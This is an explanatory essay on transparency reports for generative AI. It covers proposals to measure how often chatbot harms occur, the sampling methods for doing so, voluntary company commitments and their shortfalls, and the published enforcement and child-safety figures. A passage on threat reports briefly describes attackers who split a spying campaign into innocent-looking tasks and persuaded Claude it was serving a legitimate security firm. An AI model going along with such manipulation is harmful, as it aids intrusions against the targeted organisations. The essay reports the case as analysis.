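# Transparency Reports for Generative AI and the Case for Voluntary Self-Regulation

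## What were AI companies asked to report, and could they measure it?

A transparency report is a public report that a company issues at regular intervals, with figures on how people use its service and how it enforces its rules. Internet companies have published them since 2010. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request, and its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a product runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and that many products can share. It usually comes with a usage policy, the company's rules on what customers may and may not do with it. In June 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton University, called on generative AI companies to publish transparency reports on the harm that occurs when people use their products. (A month later several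 of those companies promised the White House another sort of report, about their models and safety tests.)

### How social media companies came to count harm

The earliest transparency reports covered government requests. In April 2010, Google launched a tool that showed which governments asked it to take content down (Weintraub, *Google unveils government requests tool*, 2010). Google later called it "the first report of its kind" in *A new look for our Transparency Report*. Its first figures covered the second half of 2009, when Brazil made 3,663 requests for user data and the United States made 3,560, according to Dark Reading's *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data*.

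Other companies followed, most of them after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), six companies published such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own rules against users. New voluntary reporting has fallen steeply since 2021, though the EU's Digital Services Act now compels platforms to report.

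Facebook took the step that matters most for AI in May 2018. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, announced that the company would publish the data it used internally to judge its own removal of hate speech, nudity and terrorist propaganda. In the guide that came with the data, Schultz and Rosen (2018), in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, kept two kinds of number apart. An enforcement count is the number of violations a company caught or accounts it banned. Prevalence is the share of everything people saw that broke the rules, whether or not the company noticed. (For a chatbot, it is the share of all interactions in which a given harm occurs.)

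Schultz and Rosen gave the example of a spam attack. If spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times and Facebook deletes every copy, the enforcement count rises by 10 million. The increase reflects how clumsy the spammers were more than how good Facebook is at finding spam, and it doesn't show whether a few people saw each post or thousands did. The next month the count falls, even if detection has improved. Schultz and Rosen gave the same warning about the "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. That rate can reach 99% while people still see a great deal of the content, because it doesn't count content the company never removed.

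Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. By 2021 the company treated prevalence as its most important measure. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) reported that hate speech accounted for about five of every 10,000 views.

### The proposal of June 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted figures of this sort from AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published their article on 26 June 2023. They open with a string of questions. How often do chatbots mislead people who use them for self-diagnosis? How often do AI search engines defame someone? How often do users get past the filters? Each time the answer is "We don't know." The debate about AI harm, they conclude, is taking place in a "data vacuum". For each category of harmful output, they ask a company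 to:

- define the harm and explain how it detects it;
- say how often the harm occurred in the reporting period;
- describe how it enforces its terms of service, where the harm breaks them, and analyse how well that works;
- describe the safeguards against the harm, such as filters, and analyse how well those work.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three kinds of harm. People can use a tool to harm others, for example by making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. They can also rely too heavily on wrong answers, for example when a user asks about their state's divorce laws and doesn't know that the reply is unreliable. And a tool can produce something objectionable that nobody requested, as when the avatar app Lensa turned women's selfies into sexualised images. Usage policies deal mainly with deliberate misuse, so a company that reported only policy violations would leave out most of the wrong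 answers and unrequested sexualised images.

Generative AI needs transparency reports more than social media did because outsiders can see less of how it is used. Much of what appears on a social network is public, so journalists who distrust a company's figures can check for themselves. ProPublica reporters did so repeatedly and found discriminatory advertisements that Facebook claimed to have dealt with. With a chatbot, users see only their own conversations, the company can see all of them, and outsiders see none. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratory tests cannot make up for this, because harm depends at least as much on what people do with a model as on the model itself.

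Reporting would start with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and with tools for high-risk settings such as medicine, law and hiring. Open models, which anyone can download, need different treatment because their developers cannot see what happens on other people's machines and so have nothing to count. Most people lack the hardware or expertise to run a large model and will use a copy hosted by a cloud service, which can see the traffic. The cloud service would therefore be responsible for reporting. A determined abuser could still run the model at home, so the reports would probably understate the worst deliberate misuse.

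### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Reviewing every conversation would be too expensive for any company, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often harmful chats occur. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million chats in a quarter. The company draws 10,000 of them at random, and reviewers working from a written definition judge 30 to be harmful. The estimated prevalence is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. The standard error is √(0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.055 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 0.19% to 0.41%. Over the whole quarter, that is about 300,000 harmful chats, plus or minus 110,000.

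Suppose the company also announces that its filters correctly caught 120,000 harmful chats. If the estimated total is 300,000, the filters missed about 60%, though sampling error means the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. Dividing the violations caught by the estimated total gives recall, the share of violations that moderation finds, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*.

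Random sampling quickly becomes less useful as harms get rarer. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 chats would still happen 1,000 times in the quarter, which is a lot if the harm is practical help with a suicide. Yet a random sample of 10,000 chats would have roughly a 90% chance of containing no cases. Even then, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 chats, by the statistician's rule of thumb that zero cases among *n* random chats are compatible with a rate of up to 3/*n*. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. That takes about 96 ÷ prevalence chats, which is some 32,000 for the 0.3% harm and 9.6 million for the rare one.

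Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, faced this limit with real conversations. They audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Zero failures in 600 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.5%. The team also had an AI judge search 20,000 conversations for signs of risk. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the product's safety classifier, an automated system that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless, had not. They found three self-harm conversations in which the chatbot had given no crisis resources.

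A classifier can guide the sampling. In the invented case, suppose it marks 1 million of the 100 million chats as risky, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers then read 5,000 chats from the risky million and 5,000 from the other 99 million. They can expect to find about four harmful chats instead of a tenth of one. Reviewers read one in 200 of the risky chats, so each harmful chat found there counts as 200, while each one found in the remainder counts as 19,800. With those weights, the estimate is right on average, even if the classifier is poor.

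The published figure will be right on average but too low in most quarters. About 99 times in 100, the sample will include none of the 200 harmful chats that the classifier missed. On the rare occasions when it includes one, that chat will add 19,800 chats to the estimate.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run such a system daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that it finds 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In their simulations, weighting the sample by the classifier's score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but weighting it too heavily, by the fourth power of the score, produced an interval nearly three times as wide as the narrowed one. Wei and colleagues found a smaller gain, at best halving the labelling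 effort, but 4.1% of their test comments were toxic, and the method helps less when harms are common.

Who should do the labelling is a point of real disagreement. Wei and colleagues insist on human judgement, because a classifier's own mistakes bias the result. Dobi and colleagues give the bulk of the work to a large language model, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%, and use people to check it. Their own error analysis shows where this breaks down. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it reports are false. A correction exists:

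true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 90%, the model in this example would measure 0.19%, and the formula corrects that to 0.1%. But for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 chats, the same model would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, and even a small error in the assumed false-positive rate would be larger than the true rate of harm. Automated labels therefore suit common harms, but for rare ones a person still needs to read the chats the model flags, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2023.

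AI companies can draw the samples from their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 700,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, to track unwanted behaviour such as encouraging emotional dependence. A sample of 700,000 would contain about seven cases of a harm that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations. Seven cases are enough to establish that the harm exists, but too few to show whether it is becoming more common.

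### Objections

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist, first because of the cost. Covering the world's languages is expensive, and medical, legal or financial answers require expert reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI companies already push many of their costs onto others and that this expense is justified. They add that the companies already employ moderators who could do much of the labelling, though the work is often traumatic and badly paid. Bommasani and colleagues relay another concern from critics of social media reports, that money spent on reporting may come out of the budget for reducing harm.

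Pinterest's savings greatly weaken the cost objection for harms an ordinary reviewer can recognise. Expert review also looks affordable in at least one field. In the Ash audit, software narrowed 20,000 conversations to about 340 for clinicians to read, and the clinicians agreed with each other on 97% of them. Legal advice would be harder to review because the reviewer has to know the law where the user lives.

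Reporting could also harm a company's reputation and possibly expose it to liability. A company that publishes a bad number gives material to journalists and plaintiffs, while a competitor that publishes nothing looks better. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that exposing poor performance is the purpose of the reports. They add that silence will itself damage a company's reputation if people come to recognise the value of transparency, but this argument depends heavily on that condition. Pinterest described its measurement system down to the formulas but kept the actual prevalence levels confidential, citing legal and regulatory obligations. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should require the reports if companies will not volunteer them.

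Companies may also fear that usage data would show rivals what to build. The article argues that the market is already too concentrated, so consumers and the market as a whole would benefit from one company's loss. In any case, a table of harm rates would reveal less to rivals than a breakdown of how customers use the product.

The article does not discuss user privacy, which may be the most awkward objection. The published reports contain only totals, but to produce them somebody has to read what people told a chatbot about their illness or their marriage. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), offers a partial solution, which is to label the AI's responses and avoid using users' messages as far as possible. The team built detectors for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting the AI as better than human relationships.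 Tested against human labels, the best detector was right in 86% of the cases it flagged and found 76% of all cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

This helps less with other harms. A chatbot's reply often repeats what the user confided, and nobody can tell whether a medical answer is wrong without reading the question. Akpinar and colleagues also point out that psychological harm can build up over many conversations and depends on the person, so a single chat may not reveal it, and no sampling scheme removes this difficulty. Their figures count risky behaviour by the AI, and the company's logs do not show how many users came to harm.

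### Six design principles and the problem of checking

A company can measure carefully and still mislead if it alone decides what to measure. To address this problem, a 2024 paper by Stanford University researcher Bommasani and seven co-authors, including Narayanan and Kapoor, drew six design principles from the record of social media reports. Platforms already do fairly well on three: putting all the information in one place (centralisation), arranging it under fixed questions (structure), and explaining it to readers who do not know the product (contextualisation).

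The other three address faults in the existing reports. Independent specification means that someone other than the company chooses the metrics, since platforms have tended to report on matters that flatter them. The choice can greatly change how well a system appears to perform. Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments. It found only a third of the toxic ones. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it sorted correctly, was still nearly 95% because most comments were harmless, and a company free to choose its metrics would publish that figure.

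Standardisation means that every company reports the same items in the same form. Platforms count differently, so readers cannot compare or add up their figures. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, thinks standardisation may be easier for AI because foundation models resemble one another more than social networks do.

The last principle is that companies disclose their methods, and a later report from Meta shows why. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Without that note, a reader would conclude that Instagram had more nudity.

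Bommasani and colleagues take the content of the reports from the 100 yes-or-no questions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scoring of what AI companies disclose. Their proposal is therefore far broader than the 2023 article's, covering training data, labour, energy and model tests. Only a few lines concern violations of the usage policy, for which they recommend the same random sampling. They also let a company leave an item blank if it states the reason, such as cost, liability or competition, which are the reasons companies would most likely give for withholding harm figures.

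A report could satisfy all six principles and still be wrong. The 2024 paper acknowledges that platforms rarely give outsiders enough access to check the numbers. Some critics regard transparency reports as marketing. Bernard expects the same problems with AI reports unless someone mandates audits or independent access.

Facebook has tried both expert review and a formal audit. An outside advisory group judged the company's accuracy checks well designed "if executed as described", according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Auditors went further in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), giving the opinion that the enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". So an outsider can check such figures, at least against specified criteria, but that check doesn't show whether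 the criteria capture the harm.

A dispute over hate speech shows how much outsiders can establish without access to a company's data. Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically in January 2025, and removals on Facebook fell by 79%, yet reported prevalence barely changed. In *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian group, argues that this should be impossible. It says that either Meta had been deleting huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or its metric fails to capture what people do see. The group also objects to the tiny percentages Meta reports, and calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see 577,430 hateful items a year, or nearly six each. The first explanation is more plausible than the group suggests, because the number of deletions can change without a matching change in views, as in the example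 of the 10 million spam posts. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to re-examine the views that Meta sampled and the labels its reviewers gave them.

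## Did voluntary commitments produce the information?

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 did include public reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July of that year. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises:

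- have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry;
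- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Breaking one carries no penalty, and the White House set up no system for monitoring compliance.

### What the reporting promise covers

Under the sixth promise, a company reports its model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The report should include the safety tests the company ran, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

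A company can write all of this before any customer uses the model. Adversarial tests might show that a model gives dangerous advice in 2 of 100 hostile conversations, but not how many customers start such conversations or how often the model gives bad advice to people who ask in good faith. The promise therefore leaves out the rate of harm in actual use, which is the central one of Narayanan and Kapoor's four demands.

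Bommasani and colleagues made the gap visible in 2024 by comparing the commitments with the 100 disclosure items of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Seven items matched. Six of them concern the model itself: central documentation, descriptions of its capabilities, limitations and risks, and tests for accidental and deliberate harm. The only match that concerns use after release is a statement of permitted and prohibited uses, which tells readers the company's rules and nothing about how customers behave. Two other voluntary codes from 2023 matched slightly more items:

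| Voluntary code | Building the model | The model itself | Release and use | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Canada's code of conduct | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| G7 code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued its code in October 2023. Individual companies did not sign it, though they had signed the American one. Its five items on use cover permitted and prohibited uses, telling people when they are dealing with an AI, a policy on user data, and two kinds of documentation for businesses that build on the model. A company could supply all five without counting harmful conversations.

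Bommasani and colleagues also examined three binding or proposed measures. None of the six policies required companies to disclose how they enforce their usage policies. Only one person coded each policy, so the difference between seven matches and nine means little, but one coder's judgement is less likely to explain an item missing from all six.

Canada's code came closest to covering harm in use. A provision outside the 100 items asks developers to keep a database of incidents that people report after release. Like an enforcement count, this database would miss whatever nobody reported. Of the White House signatories, only Cohere, IBM and Scale AI had endorsed the code by February 2024.

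### Did the companies keep their promises?

The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and scores each company on documents published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

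A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a low score may have complied without disclosing it. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of their compliance. They sometimes have good reason not to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

Other features of the scoring push the average up. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no models that produce sound or images. A company could also earn a point without its promise having changed what it did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do anyway.

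Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, but the study gives two averages for this, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which would make the average 17%, but the table of scores gives it full marks, which would make the average 22.9%.

Undisclosed compliance can't explain a low score on public reporting, because a report that outsiders can't find is not public. The average score for public reporting was 64%. Every company but Apple stated what its models should not be used for. Only seven discussed risks to society, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven reporting points. Even information that the companies had promised to publish was therefore often missing, most often the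 safety evaluations.

The evidence only partly supports the accusation that Google broke its promise to publish reports with new models. Wang and colleagues gave Google six of the seven reporting points, withholding the one for adversarial testing. The next year, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed Google's Gemini 2.5 and the main models of 12 other companies. By its standard, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and disclosed the results at release.

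On this evidence, Google reported late or incompletely, but the promise is worded too loosely to prove a breach. It sets no deadline, and its scope is unclear. The July 2023 version applies to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Gemini 2.5 is easily covered if the frontier stays where it was in 2023. If the frontier moves with every rival's release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than all existing ones.

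### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than the White House commitments. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Kapoor co-wrote it, and Narayanan sits on its advisory board. Bommasani helped lead it and also worked on the study of the White House commitments, so most of this evidence comes from a small group of people who favour more disclosure. But they publish the reasons for their scores, which lets others check them.

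The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that companies will disclose more without a law. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. On average, each disclosed new information on more than 16 of the 100 items.

Much of the steep fall in 2025 reflects a change in how transparency was measured. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, altered 36, making several of them stricter, and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, which lowered the overall average.

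Some companies disclosed less over time, regardless of changes in the questions they were asked. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. More relevant here, it also disclosed less about enforcement. Its document on GPT-4 described how reviewers and classifiers looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found the equivalent document for its later model o3 much sparser, with a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules.

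Disclosure was weakest on training data, computing power, and what happens after release. Companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data, such as how much people use a model, for what and where. They earned 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products. Without IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, the average for usage data drops to 13%. Google and Meta scored zero on usage data, and OpenAI scored 20%. Anthropic scored 60%, partly because it published studies of how people use its chatbot Claude. By contrast, every company published its list of permitted and prohibited uses.

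Even a company with a perfect score would not give the public what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, because none of the 100 questions asks for prevalence. One asks for statistics on how a company enforces its usage policy, which would produce enforcement counts.

IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, shows that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM answered every question about how it built its model, including the energy used and the cost, about $10 million. The score is weaker evidence that a company can disclose how its models are used. IBM and Writer sell to other businesses and told the researchers that they lack important information about what those businesses do with their models. Under the 2025 rules, a company earns the point on several questions if it admits it lacks the information and names who holds it. Part of IBM's 80% on usage data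 may therefore come from such admissions.

The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, or from 74% to 30% of those approached, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the results. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and all five had promised the White House that they would report publicly. Declining an academic survey doesn't break that promise, but it lets a company easily avoid precise questions.

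### The case for voluntary measures

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The White House had signed up 15 companies by September 2023, while the EU's rules for foundation models took effect in August 2025, with penalties a year later. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods and aim for something better than minimising their legal risk. The freedom to experiment mattered in 2023, when nobody had an established way to count the harm done by chatbots. A law passed then might have required the wrong measure for years.

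Voluntary codes can also stay consistent across countries with different legal systems. Anthropic has a public page that lists its promises to various governments, shows where they overlap and links them to what it has done. Wang and colleagues present this page as a model for other companies, although it gives only Anthropic's own view of its record.

A company can also withhold a figure when publishing it would do damage. Google declined to tell the Index's researchers how much computing power it uses, saying that any benefit was "outweighed by the risk of disclosure of trade secrets" and that such numbers could help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. This argument is reasonable for computing power and model design but weak for harm rates, which reveal almost nothing about how a model works. For the effects of its models after release, Google instead cited the complexity of measuring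 them. Such measurement is difficult, but random sampling already solves much of the problem for common harms.

Customers can also create pressure without government help. IBM advertises its models with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust", and scores on the 2025 Index suggest that business customers do demand it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 23. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions and enough money at stake to get answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck has neither that reason nor that much money at stake. Market pressure is therefore weakest in consumer use, where many of the harms that worried Narayanan and Kapoor occur.

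Companies seem to disclose more when asked precise questions. Wang and colleagues found hardly any public evidence on the security of model weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described how they prevent theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to companies' disclosures in response to the Index. The two studies cover different companies and use different tests, so the gain is hard to measure. Still, the companies could evidently say more about security than they had volunteered.

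### The case against

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment pays no fine, and usually nobody checks. It can sign and do nothing, or do part of what it promised and describe the result too vaguely for outsiders to tell what it left out. Wang and colleagues warn that signing can itself create the illusion of action.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing documents on its models, although the researchers read that promise as requiring more than public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. The wording of the commitments leaves room for such claims. For example, a promise to "protect children" could refer to blocking abusive images or to monitoring how young children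 use a chatbot. Meta received the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Better-drafted promises could fix part of this. Wang and colleagues recommend that promises state what would count as fulfilling them and fit each company's role, and that each company report publicly, perhaps six months later, on what it did about each promise. Such a report would also help show whether a promise had changed the company's behaviour. But companies can abandon a voluntary report as easily as the promise it describes, and the halving of submissions to the Index shows how quickly they can stop taking part.

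A voluntary promise does not protect the company that publishes first from lawsuits and bad headlines. Wan and colleagues think liability may explain why companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. They also found that five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked close together in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, companies that report voluntarily will disclose only enough to avoid embarrassment.

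Companies may already be disclosing more partly because they expect disclosure to become compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, their plans for handling dangerous AI capabilities, as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the deadlines were the cause. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still judges that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

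## What do AI companies now publish about use and harm?

Since Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a data vacuum in 2023, several companies have begun to publish figures from real use, mostly enforcement counts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse.

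### What 11.4 million bans can show

Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year, so the number rose almost eightfold. This increase doesn't show that misuse rose. Claude may have gained users, but outsiders can't calculate the rate of bans because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts alongside them. The company may also have become better at detecting violations. A single operator with many accounts can also inflate the count, as the spammers did in Facebook's example.

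Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service, or its policy on supported regions, which limits where people may use Claude. Someone who makes a harmless request from an unsupported country can therefore add as much to the total number of bans as someone who asks for ransomware. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason, so readers can learn very little about harm from it.

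Appeals came to about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that Anthropic granted rose from 3.3% in the second half of 2025 to 10.6% in the first half of 2026. This suggests that a larger share of the bans were mistakes, although more lenient reviewers would produce the same change. Anthropic overturned only 0.4% of all bans in the later period, but that figure doesn't show how many were mistakes, because most banned users never appeal. A spammer with spare accounts has no reason to, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead.

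Narayanan and Kapoor's third demand was for an analysis of how well enforcement works. Appeals are a partial measure of how often Anthropic wrongly bans people, but they don't measure how many violations it misses.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page, which collects such figures, gives no total for banned accounts. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains that the company looks for violations with classifiers, blocklists, user reports and human reviewers, and that it may warn users, restrict them or close their accounts. It gives no figures for any of these actions.

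### Child-safety reports

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material that they find, so they have to keep some record of it anyway. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and the two companies may not look equally hard, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous for children than Claude.

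Most of Anthropic's reports concern images that people uploaded to Claude. In 12,614 cases (84%), software matched a file to the digital fingerprint of a known abuse image. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. The figures are useful for studying how abuse images circulate, but they contain little about what Claude produces.

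Even the trend is hard to read, because Anthropic changed what it counted. It published the number of pieces of content (5,005) for the second half of 2025, but the number of reports for the next half-year. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since one report can cover several pieces of content or none. For example, OpenAI's 126,597 reports contained only 126,226 pieces of content.

The figures from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, conflict. Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote in reply to questions from Senator Charles Grassley that xAI had sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026. But in its July lawsuit against a Grok user, xAI put its 2026 total so far at 73,604 reports, with 52,222 accounts taken down (Quartz, 2026). The April figure may include old reports that xAI had resubmitted with fuller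 details for 28,255 users. At one report per user, these would explain only about half of the gap.

The same letter shows why a high count can mislead: a report counts the same whether or not it includes the details police need. NCMEC had told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked such details, and the company then rebuilt its system to include names, email addresses and other data.

Google, Meta and Microsoft publish totals that combine their chatbots with much larger businesses. Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* gives 111,931 reports to NCMEC for 2025 across consumer services such as OneDrive, Outlook, Xbox and Bing, with no separate figure for its chatbot Copilot. Meta sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports across the whole company in a single quarter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Google reports on child abuse material across all its services but gives no figure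 for its chatbot Gemini.

Google has started to tag files that look AI-generated. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reported about 50,000 such files in 30 days, or roughly 6% of the files the system analysed. These include pictures made with a rival's software and uploaded to Google, so the figure measures how much AI-made abuse material reaches Google and can't be used to work out how much Gemini makes. Brooks also offers as proof of "technological efficacy" that automated tools found 99.57% of the content Google reported, but that figure has the same flaw as Facebook's proactive rate.

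### Cases of misuse

Threat reports describe particular cases in which people misused a company's AI. Anthropic published three in 2025. Its August report described a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November the company described a spying campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and convinced Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm. They got into a small number of the targets.

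These cases give details that a total of banned accounts doesn't. The spying case shows how a safeguard failed, which is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth demand, and other companies can look for the same trick on their own systems. But three reports a year are no substitute for the reasons behind millions of bans. Anthropic can describe only the cases it noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish, so a reader can't tell whether the extortion case was the only one of its kind or one of 500.

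Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) shares a name with the reports the 2023 article proposed, but its headline numbers measure the company's own work. Microsoft made nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as "AI-derived harm" and 28% as no vulnerability. Such numbers depend heavily on how many outside researchers look for flaws, and an ordinary user who receives bad advice is unlikely to write to a security response centre.

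### What companies learn from chat logs

Companies have also published studies of ordinary use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to analyse conversations without having employees read them. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that contain too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a sample of one million conversations with Claude, web and mobile app development accounted for over 10%, education for over 7% and business strategy for nearly 6%.

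Discarding small groups protects users, since a description that fits only three people might identify them, and the study would not be acceptable without this rule. But the rule also removes rare harms from the published results, so the study is a poor way to find out how many people get help stalking someone, for example.

OpenAI's counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and had AI classifiers label one message from each, so that no researcher read the messages. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care accounted for 5.7% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection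 for 1.9%.

The team also tried to measure quality by using a classifier to estimate, from the user's next message, whether the user was satisfied. By mid-2025, interactions classified as good were more than four times as common as those classified as bad. But satisfaction is a weak test of accuracy, because a user who believes a wrong answer about divorce law will still seem satisfied.

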